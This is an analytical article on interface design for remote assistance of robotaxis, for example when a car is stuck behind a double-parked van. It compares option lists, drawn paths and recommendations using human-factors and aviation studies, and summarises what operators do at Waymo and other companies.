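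Nick and colleagues' poster on this experiment also gives the average times, which were 16.9 seconds for one method and 20.2 for the other. The shorter time is presumably for picking from the list, which the poster describes as potentially more efficient. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.013) and would also be significant in a two-sided one. Workload was about 47 out of 100 for both methods.

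People first touched the screen after 12.9 seconds with the faster method and 15.7 with the slower one, then needed another 4.1 and 4.6 seconds to finish. So if picking was the faster method, 2.8 of the 3.3 seconds it saved came before the first touch. Someone who draws a path must first work out where it should go, while someone with a list only has to recognise a good one. Designers who expect a list to save mainly hand movements may therefore find that it mostly shortens the time people take to decide.

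Drawing was the worst method in ROADS, but the 18 people in the Karlsruhe study liked waypoints least, and Nick and colleagues advise dropping them. The tools could account for this difference, since a pen suits a short curve round one obstacle and dragging a mouse along hundreds of metres of road is tedious. Participants in Karlsruhe also often found setting waypoints unclear, which Nick and colleagues suggest may be because nothing fixed the number of points or the distance between them. For the van, a pen and a short line look like the better backup, but a service that often guides cars through long roadworks may want to offer waypoints too.

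### Expert rankings and a steering wheel

None of these experiments included remote driving. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht and colleagues had eight experts from research and industry compare it with the other methods. The experts watched recordings of five simulated scenes and rated six ways of helping the vehicle. Their rankings, with 1 as the best, were:

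| Method | False obstacle in bad weather | Unmapped roadworks | Car parked at a junction | Double-parked car, solid line | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a suggested path | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Correcting the vehicle's perception | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Setting waypoints | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Drawing a path | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Remote driving | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
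| Remote driving with collision avoidance | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The fourth scene is almost identical to the robotaxi's problem, and picking a path tied for first place there with correcting the car's perception. The second result is harder to understand, because telling the car that the vehicle ahead is parked doesn't permit it to cross the line. Brecht and colleagues had built the scenes so that every method could solve them, so the experts may have assumed that a correction could also change where the car was allowed to drive.

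Picking came only third at the roadworks, although it won easily at those in ROADS. The vehicles in ROADS always had a correct path to offer, but the experts' vehicle couldn't detect the lanes between the cones, and software that can't find the lanes is unlikely to suggest good paths along them. Whether a list is the best method at roadworks therefore depends on why the vehicle stopped.

The low ranking of drawing also needs a caveat, because the experts assumed that a vehicle following a drawn path would not avoid collisions by itself, but in ROADS it did.

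Averaged over the five scenes, the experts ranked picking second for speed and for low mental demand, and first for limiting the harm from an operator's mistake. But it came fifth for controllability, partly because an operator generally can't adjust the decision after sending it. The experts expected remote driving to be the slowest and most demanding of the six methods. But they ranked remote driving with collision avoidance first overall, because it works in so many situations. Brecht and colleagues recommend combining it with suggested paths and corrections to perception, and using it where the scene keeps changing, the car has to negotiate with other road users, or assistance would take several steps.

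Those rankings are informed guesses, since nobody operated a vehicle. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024), seven experts drove a one-tenth-scale car round a track about 30 metres long. They either steered it with a wheel or clicked waypoints on a map and then controlled only the speed. Steering was fastest, with a median time of 80 seconds, compared with 101 for clicking waypoints with a mouse and 111 for doing so on a touchscreen.

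At its top speed of 0.35 metres a second, the car would take about 86 seconds to travel 30 metres, so the people using the wheel must have been moving almost the whole time and cutting some corners. Most of the extra 21 seconds with the mouse was probably spent planning. A real car would cover 30 metres much faster, so planning would make up a larger share of the total time.

Participants nevertheless preferred the mouse and liked the wheel least. Median workload was 34 out of 100 with the mouse and 53 with the wheel. Wolf and colleagues call this difference significant, but they print a p-value of 0.2033, which would not be significant. The printed value may have a misplaced zero. They recommend clicking a path when there is no hurry and steering when time is short.

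The experts' expectation and the measured times could both be right. The experts assumed that an assistant would disconnect straight after answering, while the people in Wolf and colleagues' experiment controlled the car's speed to the end of the track with every method. Steering might get the car moving sooner, which matters to a passenger waiting behind the van, while a list might free the operator sooner, which matters to the company, at least when the operator doesn't have to monitor the manoeuvre. Finding out would require an experiment with both methods on the same scenes, and none of these studies tested a list of commands against a steering wheel.

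### Reacting to a lamp and judging a list

Psychology has a well-known formula for how choice slows people down, the Hick–Hyman law. William Hick published his experiments in 1952 and Ray Hyman followed in 1953. In Hick's experiments, one of several lamps came on and the participant pressed the key that belonged to it. With *n* equally likely lamps, the average reaction time was close to

*T* = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n* + 1)

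*a* is the time taken to see the lamp and move the finger, and *b* is the time added by each further bit of uncertainty. Because of the logarithm, going from three lamps to seven adds the same time as going from one to three.

Hyman showed that people also react faster when some signals are more likely than others. His version replaces the logarithm with *H*, the average uncertainty in bits:

*T* = *a* + *b* × *H*, where *H* is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the signals

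and *p* is the probability of each signal. Three equally likely signals give 1.58 bits. If one of them comes up 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, *H* falls to 0.92.

A longer list can delay the operator far more than the law suggests, because the options take time to read. With *b* at 0.15 seconds, a typical value for simple tasks, the law predicts that extending a list from three options to seven would add only 0.15 seconds. At the reading pace assumed for the van's list, about 1.3 seconds an option, the four extra options would take over five seconds to read, roughly 35 times as long.

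Hick's law doesn't cover the work of reading and judging options. His participants had learned which key belonged to which lamp, so they had nothing to read or judge. The operator has to read "Crosses the solid line for 25 metres", look for oncoming cars and decide whether the manoeuvre is acceptable, and may have to do something similar for the next option. That work grows roughly in proportion to the number of options. In the Karlsruhe experiment, people took 28 seconds to choose from only three labels, where the law would predict less than a second.

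The law better describes an operator who has already decided what to do. Someone who sees the courier on the steps and knows at once that the car should pass only needs to find a familiar button. If "Pass on the left" is always in the same place, the other buttons hardly slow that person down. The law therefore supports keeping common commands in fixed positions, but it does not justify adding a fifth path to a list the operator has never seen.

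### The cost of a failed list

A list that contains nothing acceptable costs the operator time before they start drawing. The Karlsruhe times give a rough idea of how often a service can afford this. Suppose that a list takes 28.1 seconds whether it works or not, and that after a failure the operator draws a path in another 33.6 seconds. If the list fails in a share *f* of requests, it saves time on average when

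28.1 + *f* × 33.6 < 33.6

This gives *f* < 5.5 / 33.6, or about 16%. The later experiment gives the same limit, since (20.2 − 16.9) / 20.2 is also about 16%.

This limit is much stricter than the one for the van's list, which could fail in up to 71% of requests and still save time. With those invented numbers, the list saved ten seconds when it worked, and a failure added little more than the time to read it. The calculation with the Karlsruhe times pessimistically assumes that an operator who has studied the scene for 28 seconds learns nothing that would help with drawing. In reality, they already know that the van is parked and where the oncoming cars are.

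Changing only this assumption moves the limit a long way. In general, a list saves time if *f* is below the time it saves when it works, divided by the extra time that a failure costs compared with a success. With the same saving of 5.5 seconds:

| When the list fails, the operator ... | Extra time compared with a success | The list saves time if it fails in fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| spends 28.1 seconds on it, then draws from scratch | 33.6 seconds | 16% |
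| spends 28.1 seconds on it, then draws 20 seconds faster because they know the scene | 13.6 seconds | 40% |
| rejects it after four seconds of reading, then draws | 9.5 seconds | 58% |
| picks a bad option, loses a minute, then draws from scratch | 93.6 seconds | 6% |

The last case matters most for both safety and time, because the operator hasn't noticed the failure. Counting clicks on "None of these" would miss such cases.

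All four limits depend on the 5.5-second saving, which could be due to chance and comes from labelling obstacles, not picking paths. The later experiment measured something closer to the van's list, but its estimate is also imprecise. The reported statistics are compatible with a true saving between 0.4 and 6.3 seconds, which would put the limit between 2% and 31% on the pessimistic assumption.

The averages could also be misleading if lists fail mostly in difficult scenes, because drawing takes longer in those scenes and each failure would add more time than is assumed in the table. The calculation covers only time, but a company might accept a list that saves none if its operators end a shift less tired, which is plausible given the lower workload in ROADS and in the first Karlsruhe study.

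Designers can probably do more to reduce the time lost when the list has no suitable option than to add to the few seconds saved when it has one. If the drawing tool stays open beside the list, an operator who sees a police officer waving the car back can start drawing at once, without reading the options. If an option is nearly right, the operator should be able to drag its path into shape instead of starting again. With the van, that might mean moving the suggested line half a metre further from the open door.

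## Marking one option as recommended

The list for the double-parked van gives every option equal prominence, so the operator has to compare them. The system could put a green frame round one option, such as "Pass on the left". An operator who trusts the frame can skip reading the other three, which saves about four seconds at the reading pace assumed for the list. Majstorović and Diermeyer's planner already does something like this by highlighting the path with the lowest cost.

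The recommendation comes from software that has just requested help. A planner might choose well on 99% of all streets and still choose badly on a third of the streets where it sends a request, because those are the harder ones. A company therefore has to judge the recommendations by their accuracy on requests, which may be much lower than the planner's overall accuracy.

Most of the evidence on this comes from aviation, where researchers have compared pilots who had good advice, bad advice or none.

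### Routes round a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights with bad weather ahead and asked them what the aircraft should do. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version. In the simplest, pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the computer calculated the fuel and the arrival time. In another, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. The most automated version had all these tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared.

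The suggestions helped when they were good. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten pilots who had to draw their own route went south of a storm, into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind display. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a bad route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose this route, compared with three of those who could ask for a suggestion and four of those who received one automatically.

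Layton and colleagues conclude that the design of a system can induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. That conclusion is too strong, because one pilot in ten found the same poor route without any suggestion. The groups were also very small. If the automatic suggestion had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one pilot against four would occur about 15% of the time.

Nine of the ten pilots who automatically received the computer's bad route also worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only draw routes. But several of the ten rejected a western route solely because it had moderate turbulence in its last third, then went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

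An operator could make the same mistake with the van. Suppose the system frames "Wait behind the van". The operator considers passing, sees a cyclist coming the other way, rejects the idea and returns to the framed option, although the cyclist will be gone in five seconds. The operator has considered an alternative but tested it much harder than the recommendation.

Drawing a route also made pilots look closely at where it passed the storm. On a flight from Portland, the ten pilots who drew their own route had to choose it one leg at a time. To pick one of the legs, they zoomed in and saw how close it would take them to the storm, and six of them chose to stay further away. Eighteen of the other 20 pilots took the computer's route, often after seeing it only on a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable that day, but only the pilots who drew tended to ask what would happen if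 the forecast was wrong.

The timing of a suggestion seems to matter too. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports results from 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots who used three versions of a flight-planning tool. A suggestion that arrived early in a person's own evaluation influenced both how they assessed the situation and which plan they chose. The pilots may be the same ones as in the 1994 experiment, since the number of pilots and of versions matches, but the dispatchers add new evidence.

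### A description or a command

The flight-planning computer proposed an action. A system can instead describe the situation and let the person choose what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared these approaches for pilots whose aircraft was collecting ice.

Ice makes a good test because the correct response depends on where the ice is. A pilot should lower the nose and add power if ice on the wing causes a stall, but pull back on the controls if ice on the tailplane causes it. The correct response to one problem can therefore make the other worse.

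The 27 pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight involved ice on the wing, eight involved ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it. The information on the displays was correct 70% of the time.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the wider project on aircraft icing, give these figures for how often the aircraft stalled:

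| Aid | Stalls |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

The formula for wrong reasons also applies to wrong advice. An accurate aid prevented 12 stalls per hundred flights, and an inaccurate one added 59. The aid therefore reduces the total only if it is wrong in fewer than 12 / (12 + 59), or about 17%, of cases. In this experiment it was wrong in 30% of cases. At that rate, pilots would stall on an average of 39% of flights, which is more than without the aid.

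That limit is only a rough guide. The chart doesn't separate the status display from the command display, and eight in nine rounds to 89%, so the figure may come from only a few flights. Pilots would probably also have put more trust in a more reliable aid and caught fewer of its mistakes.

When either display gave wrong information, pilots performed worse than those without an aid, and the drop was especially large when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Wrong information from the command display lowered performance more, probably because a pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, which gives them another chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit what the aircraft is doing. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that goes with each type of ice, so the pilots had evidence besides the display.

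Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues say a command may be better when someone has to respond to a problem immediately, even at the risk of a wrong action in some cases, and a status display may be better when a wrong action would be very harmful or there is time to think.

For the van, "The van is parked" is equivalent to a status display, and "Pass on the left" to a command. Unlike the pilots, who could not see their own tailplane, a remote operator can see the van on the screen and check the description by looking for the courier.

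### Does more automation do more harm when it fails?

The difference between describing and commanding is an example of the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The more of a task a system takes over, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails.

The idea is based on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation was correlated with better performance while the system worked (average rank correlation 0.51), but with worse performance after a failure (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). The harm was most likely when the system moved from interpreting information to choosing the action, that is, from describing to recommending.

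However, the failures in that part of the analysis were complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand. People know when a system has broken down, but an operator who sees a green frame round the wrong option has no warning that the system has made a mistake. The result therefore supports caution about recommendations, but it doesn't measure how often people follow a bad one.

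Researchers also disagree about whether the effect holds outside simple laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators performing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator, and they consider the evidence that it occurs in such work weak. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that this was not a proper test. The dispute matters for robotaxis because remote operators also do the job every day. With experience, they might get better at spotting bad recommendations, or they might stop checking after a long run of good ones.

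Letting a system choose doesn't always leave people less aware. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an older experiment in which people had higher situation awareness and a lower workload when the system selected among the options, although performance improved only slightly.

In the same experiment, people and the system did worse when they generated options together than when either did so alone. This may be a problem for the van's list, because the operator reads the system's options while also thinking of others.

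### Advice for a remote driver

The clearest evidence for vehicles comes from remote driving. In *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues (2023) built a system that monitors traffic and shows a remote driver what to do next. On a highway, a green arrow means "start overtaking" and a red triangle means "slow down". In town, a stop sign appears when the driver should stop for a traffic light.

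In principle, the adviser gives each possible action a score and recommends the highest:

Score = sum over all goals of (weight of the goal × how well the action meets it)

For the traffic light, avoiding collisions has a weight of 0.4 and obeying the light 0.25. The remaining 0.35 covers avoiding emergency braking, keeping a safe distance and sparing the driver mental effort. Trabelsi and colleagues had too little data to calculate reliable scores, so they instead wrote simple rules meant to give the same answers. For example, the adviser doesn't recommend overtaking if the car would hit the one in front within two seconds at its current speed, or if the left lane is slower.

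They tested it on 22 people, mostly computer science students, who drove simulated cars with the arrow keys. Everyone did three overtaking and three traffic-light tasks with the advice, and the same number without it. Half had the advice first, so practice can't easily explain the results.

| Measure | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light violations per person | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Collisions in 66 overtaking tasks | 15 | 15 |
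| Efficiency of overtaking, as rated by observers (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 4.79 |
| Safety of overtaking, as rated by observers (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.73 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 40.8 | 47.6 |

Red-light violations across the whole group fell from about 18 to about four. Workload and efficiency also improved significantly, but the difference in safety could be due to chance.

The number of collisions while overtaking stayed the same. There was nearly one for every four tasks, though Trabelsi and colleagues call the number low. Many of these drivers must have been struggling to control the car, and an arrow showing when to overtake doesn't help with steering.

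The traffic light was also an easy case for advice. The driver can check the recommendation at a glance, and an unnecessary stop usually delays the trip by only a few seconds. An arrow that wrongly recommends overtaking could cause a crash, and the driver has to check several moving cars to notice the mistake. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that people may have found the stop sign easier to follow because the reason for it was obvious.

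The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how many drivers would have followed a green arrow into an occupied lane. The researchers warn that incorrect advice, or too much of it, can increase a driver's workload.

Eriksson and colleagues had earlier tested coloured markings laid over the road for people taking over from an automated car. According to Trabelsi and colleagues, the markings led to more correct decisions to brake or overtake. In the same study, a sphere that only marked the obstacle didn't improve decisions. These results fit the view that commands suit urgent problems.

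Even a good recommendation doesn't show the operator the judgements behind it. In the traffic-light weights, the goals other than avoiding collisions add up to 0.6, so together they could outweigh collision avoidance. For the van, somebody at the company would have to decide how many minutes of delay justify crossing a solid line. The operator would see only a green frame, but may be the one responsible for the manoeuvre's legality.

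### Automation bias without a highlight

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People may do something wrong because the system advised it, as when a pilot treats the wing for ice that is on the tail, or fail to do something necessary because the system didn't prompt them. Removing the green frame around the recommended option mainly helps prevent the first kind, because an unmarked list can still leave out the right action.

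Suppose the software has mistaken the van for the end of a queue and offers "Wait", "Turn round" and "Ask the passenger", with none highlighted. The operator compares the likely delays, decides that the queue will probably move soon and chooses to wait. The operator has reasoned carefully, but only about the three options on the screen. The lack of an option to pass the van also falsely suggests that there is nothing to pass.

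Layton and colleagues warn of this danger when they discuss how to improve their program. They propose, but did not test, having the computer find the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They add that people might still fixate on the routes it offers and miss a better one.

It would still improve on a list built from a single guess. For the van, the system would offer the best action if the van is parked and the best action if it is waiting in traffic. The operator would then have to find out which is true to choose sensibly.

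The order of the options can also act as a weak recommendation. If the top option is usually right, operators will learn to start there and may stop reading when it seems good enough. Keeping each option in a fixed position avoids this and also helps to prevent wrong clicks. Preselecting an option effectively recommends it, so a designer who wants a neutral list should leave every option unselected.

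### Showing the reasons and the doubt

A system that recommends an option can also show its confidence in that recommendation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 flight instructors each flew 28 approaches with a decision aid for icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight.

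Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. This last result may be the most useful for remote assistance, because an operator who has approved the wrong manoeuvre can often still stop it.

The icing figures can illustrate why a changing confidence figure helps. Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when it reports high confidence and 75% when it reports low confidence, and the two cases are equally common. Pilots who always relied on it would stall in about 29% of flights, hardly better than the 30% without an aid. If they relied on it only when it reported high confidence, and otherwise did as well as pilots without an aid, they would stall in about 26%.

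As with a percentage in the stated reason, this works only if the system's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. A robotaxi that has encountered thousands of queues and few double-parked vans may well have high confidence that it is in a queue when it is actually behind a double-parked van.

Reasons may be more useful than a percentage, because an operator can compare them with the video. Slides from NASA state that transparency can reduce the problems that come with highly automated aids when they fail, because it supports situation awareness. Here, transparency means letting people see how the system reached its advice. For the van, the difference might look like this:

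| Recommendation | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Pass on the left" | Accept it or start from scratch |
| "Pass on the left. Confidence 80%." | Be a little more careful |
| "Pass on the left. Van stationary for 90 seconds, hazards on, nobody in the driver's seat." | Check each fact on the video |
| "Pass on the left. View of the oncoming lane blocked beyond 40 metres." | Look for another camera or wait |

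The last two versions can also show what the software has missed. If the reasons include the hazard lights and the empty seat but not the person lying on the pavement, the operator knows that the recommendation did not account for that person.

However, the version with the three facts takes about four seconds to read, roughly the time the frame was supposed to save. The extra time is worthwhile if the operator makes a better decision, but a company that wants recommendations only to shorten handling times will gain little. Good reasons may also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, particularly when the operator has no time to check them.

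### Choosing before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to hide the recommendation until the operator has made a choice. If the choice matches the recommendation, the car continues. If not, the system shows the recommendation and prompts the operator to reconsider.

Smith et al. found that an early suggestion influences a person's view of the situation, which supports this. But relying on human judgement alone is also risky. The pilots who drew their own routes considered the uncertainty of the forecast more, but some missed the headwind, and one chose a route to San Antonio that used 24% more fuel than the better western one. If the recommendation came after the operator's choice, the operator could judge the scene without its influence and still benefit from the computer's calculations.

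A simplified example shows how much this might help. Suppose the only possible answers are to wait or to pass. Suppose also that operators working alone choose wrongly in 10% of requests, the software does so in 15%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

- They disagree in 22% of requests (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15).
- They agree on the wrong answer in 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15).
- If a second look settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, another 4.4% end badly.

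The overall error rate is then about 6%. An operator who accepted every recommendation would be wrong 15% of the time, which is worse than having no recommendation.

If a second look takes ten seconds, it adds an average of 2.2 seconds to each request. That would lengthen the average wait by about seven seconds for the single operator with 30 requests an hour and a handling time of 60 seconds. The delay seems modest given that the second look would avoid two fifths of the mistakes.

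The assumption that the operator's and the software's mistakes are unrelated is weak. If a tree hides the courier from every camera, both may conclude that the van is in traffic, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. Operators might also learn to click anything quickly to see the "real" answer. A service could discourage this by revealing the software's choice only when it differs from the operator's.

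Letting people ask for advice is a weaker safeguard. In Layton and colleagues' middle version, the pilots decided when to request a route, but some requested one after only a brief look at the weather. Three of the ten still took the dangerous route to San Antonio. Both methods take time, so neither suits a driver who has to brake within seconds.

### Advice that suits the operator

People may disagree with a recommendation because they weigh the risks differently, even when nobody has made a mistake. On the flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, going north of an isolated storm saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Of the 30 pilots, 17 went north, ten went south, and the rest kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. They recommend letting people create their own alternatives even when the computer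 offers some.

A system could adapt its advice to such preferences. Trabelsi and colleagues' adviser already adapts to how quickly a driver reacts. It starts with the result of a reaction test and updates its estimate each time the driver overtakes, giving the latest measurement a weight of one eighth. A slower driver therefore needs a larger gap before the green arrow appears. Each person did too few tasks for Trabelsi and colleagues to show how much this helped.

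They also cite an experiment in which intuitive but slightly suboptimal advice helped people more than the best advice, which was less intuitive. Presumably more people followed the intuitive advice. For the van, an operator who always prefers to wait might reject "Pass on the left" but accept "Wait 20 seconds, then pass if the courier is not back", which adds only a short delay.

Matching an operator's timing seems safer than matching their preferences. Advice that always resembles what the operator would have done will be popular, but it does little to protect them from their own habits. It also makes the service inconsistent, because one passenger would get past the van in 30 seconds and another would wait five minutes, depending on which operator answered. A company can instead set one rule for everybody on how much delay justifies crossing a line on the road.

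### When to leave the advice out

A wrong recommendation wastes more time than a right one saves. If marking an option saves four seconds when the recommendation is right and wastes a minute when it is wrong, it saves time overall only if fewer than about 6% of recommendations are wrong (4 / 64), assuming that operators always follow them. When software needs help because it can't interpret a scene, its recommendations are unlikely to be that accurate.

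It may do so when the problem is one that computers handle well. Finding the shortest detour round a closed road is a calculation, much like comparing the winds on either side of a storm, and an operator would do it more slowly and less accurately. The cost of a mistake matters just as much, as does the time available to notice it:

| Situation | What to show | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the seat, slow vehicle close ahead | A command, such as "Brake" | No time to interpret a description |
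| Remote driver approaching a light about to turn red | A recommendation to stop | Easy to check, and a needless stop usually costs little |
| Closed road with three possible detours | All three, with the quickest marked | The computer compares routes well |
| Van that may be parked or in traffic | A description and an unmarked list | The software doesn't know the fact that decides the answer |
| Possible collision, or a person near the wheels | A description, with the car held still | A wrong manoeuvre could injure someone |

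A bare description is therefore safest when the operator has time, can check the facts on the video, and might cause harm by following bad advice. Like the written reason, it should include only what the cameras show, because a description can also contain a wrong guess. Sarter and Schroeder's status display showed a diagnosis of where the ice was, and pilots did worse when the diagnosis was wrong than when they had no display.

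Marking an option as recommended needs particular care when the robotaxi is asking for permission. If it has a good path and lacks only permission to cross the line, its recommendation will probably be right. But the company asks for permission so that a person will check the manoeuvre independently, and a green frame round "Pass on the left" encourages the operator to skip that check.

Later in the exchange, the system could still reasonably recommend when to go. Once the operator has seen the courier and confirmed that the van is parked, the remaining question is when the oncoming lane will be clear for 25 metres. The car's sensors can measure that better than a person watching a video.

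## Requests and options in working robotaxi services

Waymo's cars and remote operators communicate mainly through questions and answers. For example, when a car reaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, it may send the operator a question about which lane the cones close. A robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked van may never show its operator a list of manoeuvres.

Operators can also influence the car's path by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposing a path. In one of Waymo's illustrations, an operator guides a car on to a private driveway to make room for a truck on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars don't normally use driveways, so this guidance works much like permission to cross a solid line.

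Operators see live video from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. They can also rewind the video, which is similar to the short recording from before the stop that Mutzenich suggested, but they have to think to do so.

### Seven replies to a US senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote operators work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent their own letters.

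| Company | What operators can do | Can they move the vehicle themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | No |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | No |
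| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or destination, nudge the vehicle a short way, lock or unlock doors, reboot systems | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Answer questions, check the cabin, suggest paths | Only with a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | No |

Waymo's 2 mph tool lets an operator prompt a car to roll forward at a fixed steering angle, which is fairly close to remote driving. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey.

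Motional's service comes closest to the list of options for the van. Its vehicle stops and sends the operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the operator can approve or replace. In the example in Motional's letter, a pick-up area is blocked, and the operator might suggest two lane changes instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. A single proposed plan is in effect a recommendation, so it carries a risk of automation bias. The letters don't describe a screen that offers several options, as the one in Waymo's patent application does.

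The companies also give their operators different information. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and can see its planned next move. Motional's operators have the outside cameras but no view or sound from the cabin. That protects passengers' privacy but could make it harder to tell why boarding is slow. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, passenger stops caused most of the unnecessary interventions. Waymo has operators check whether a car is occupied or clean.

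All seven companies say their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to ride into that path.

### How many operators, and how fast

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 operators on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. Waymo certifies each operator for particular types of request, so they don't all share one queue. A group in the United States, the Event Response Team, handles collisions, police and towing. If one type of request suddenly becomes common, operators who aren't certified for it can't help.

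According to Waymo, the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including the operator's thinking time. People in the experiments on lists and drawn paths needed between about 17 and 54 seconds for each request. Waymo's operators have more practice, and its average also includes easy tasks such as checking whether a car is clean. If 95% of requests took five seconds and 5% took three minutes, the average would still be about 14 seconds. For a passenger behind the van, the slowest requests matter more than the average.

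Waymo adds that its cars resolve most of their requests for help before an operator answers. For example, a car may request help to determine whether a van is parked, then detect the van driving away. Waymo points out that the number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much help the cars need, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of answers that changed what a car did.

No company has published either figure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to say how often their operators intervene. May Mobility and Waymo called the information confidential.

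Waymo's other numbers put an upper limit on the average time operators spend on each trip. Seventy operators can provide 4,200 minutes of work an hour, and 400,000 paid trips a week comes to about 2,400 an hour. Even if every operator were busy all the time, they would average less than two minutes per trip. The real average is presumably much lower, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

The fleet has also grown, to 4,488 vehicles in November according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At February's ratio of operators to vehicles, Waymo would need about 105 operators on duty, or fewer if requests per mile have continued to fall as the company expected.

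Motional gives the most useful figure on how requests change as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. The vehicles have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, so Motional's software might now get past the van without remote help. These shares don't show how many requests remain, but they suggest that a list of options designed for the requests of 2022 would cover today's requests poorly, since the other categories have grown from about a tenth of the interactions to nearly all of them.

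Motional also reports no crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed. This would be much stronger evidence if its operators had answered a million requests than if they had answered a thousand.

The companies plan differently for an operator who is slow to answer. An Aurora truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers. Reducing the number of robotaxis is the only one of Zoox's measures that still works when every operator is busy.

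Sometimes a person has to go to the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who needed to move a Waymo car during a shooting. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds. With Waymo's help, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. According to Waymo, the episode lasted less than three minutes, which is quick for someone unfamiliar with the car but very slow if an ambulance is waiting behind it.

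### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) explained what happened next in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides.

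The first lights went out around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and operators took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the Commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo warns that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The filing doesn't include how long cars waited for an answer, so the effect of the slow replies is hard to measure.

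In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. These stops may include some where the car drove off only after an operator's confirmation. In the remaining stops, at most 63, staff or emergency workers had to move the car by hand.

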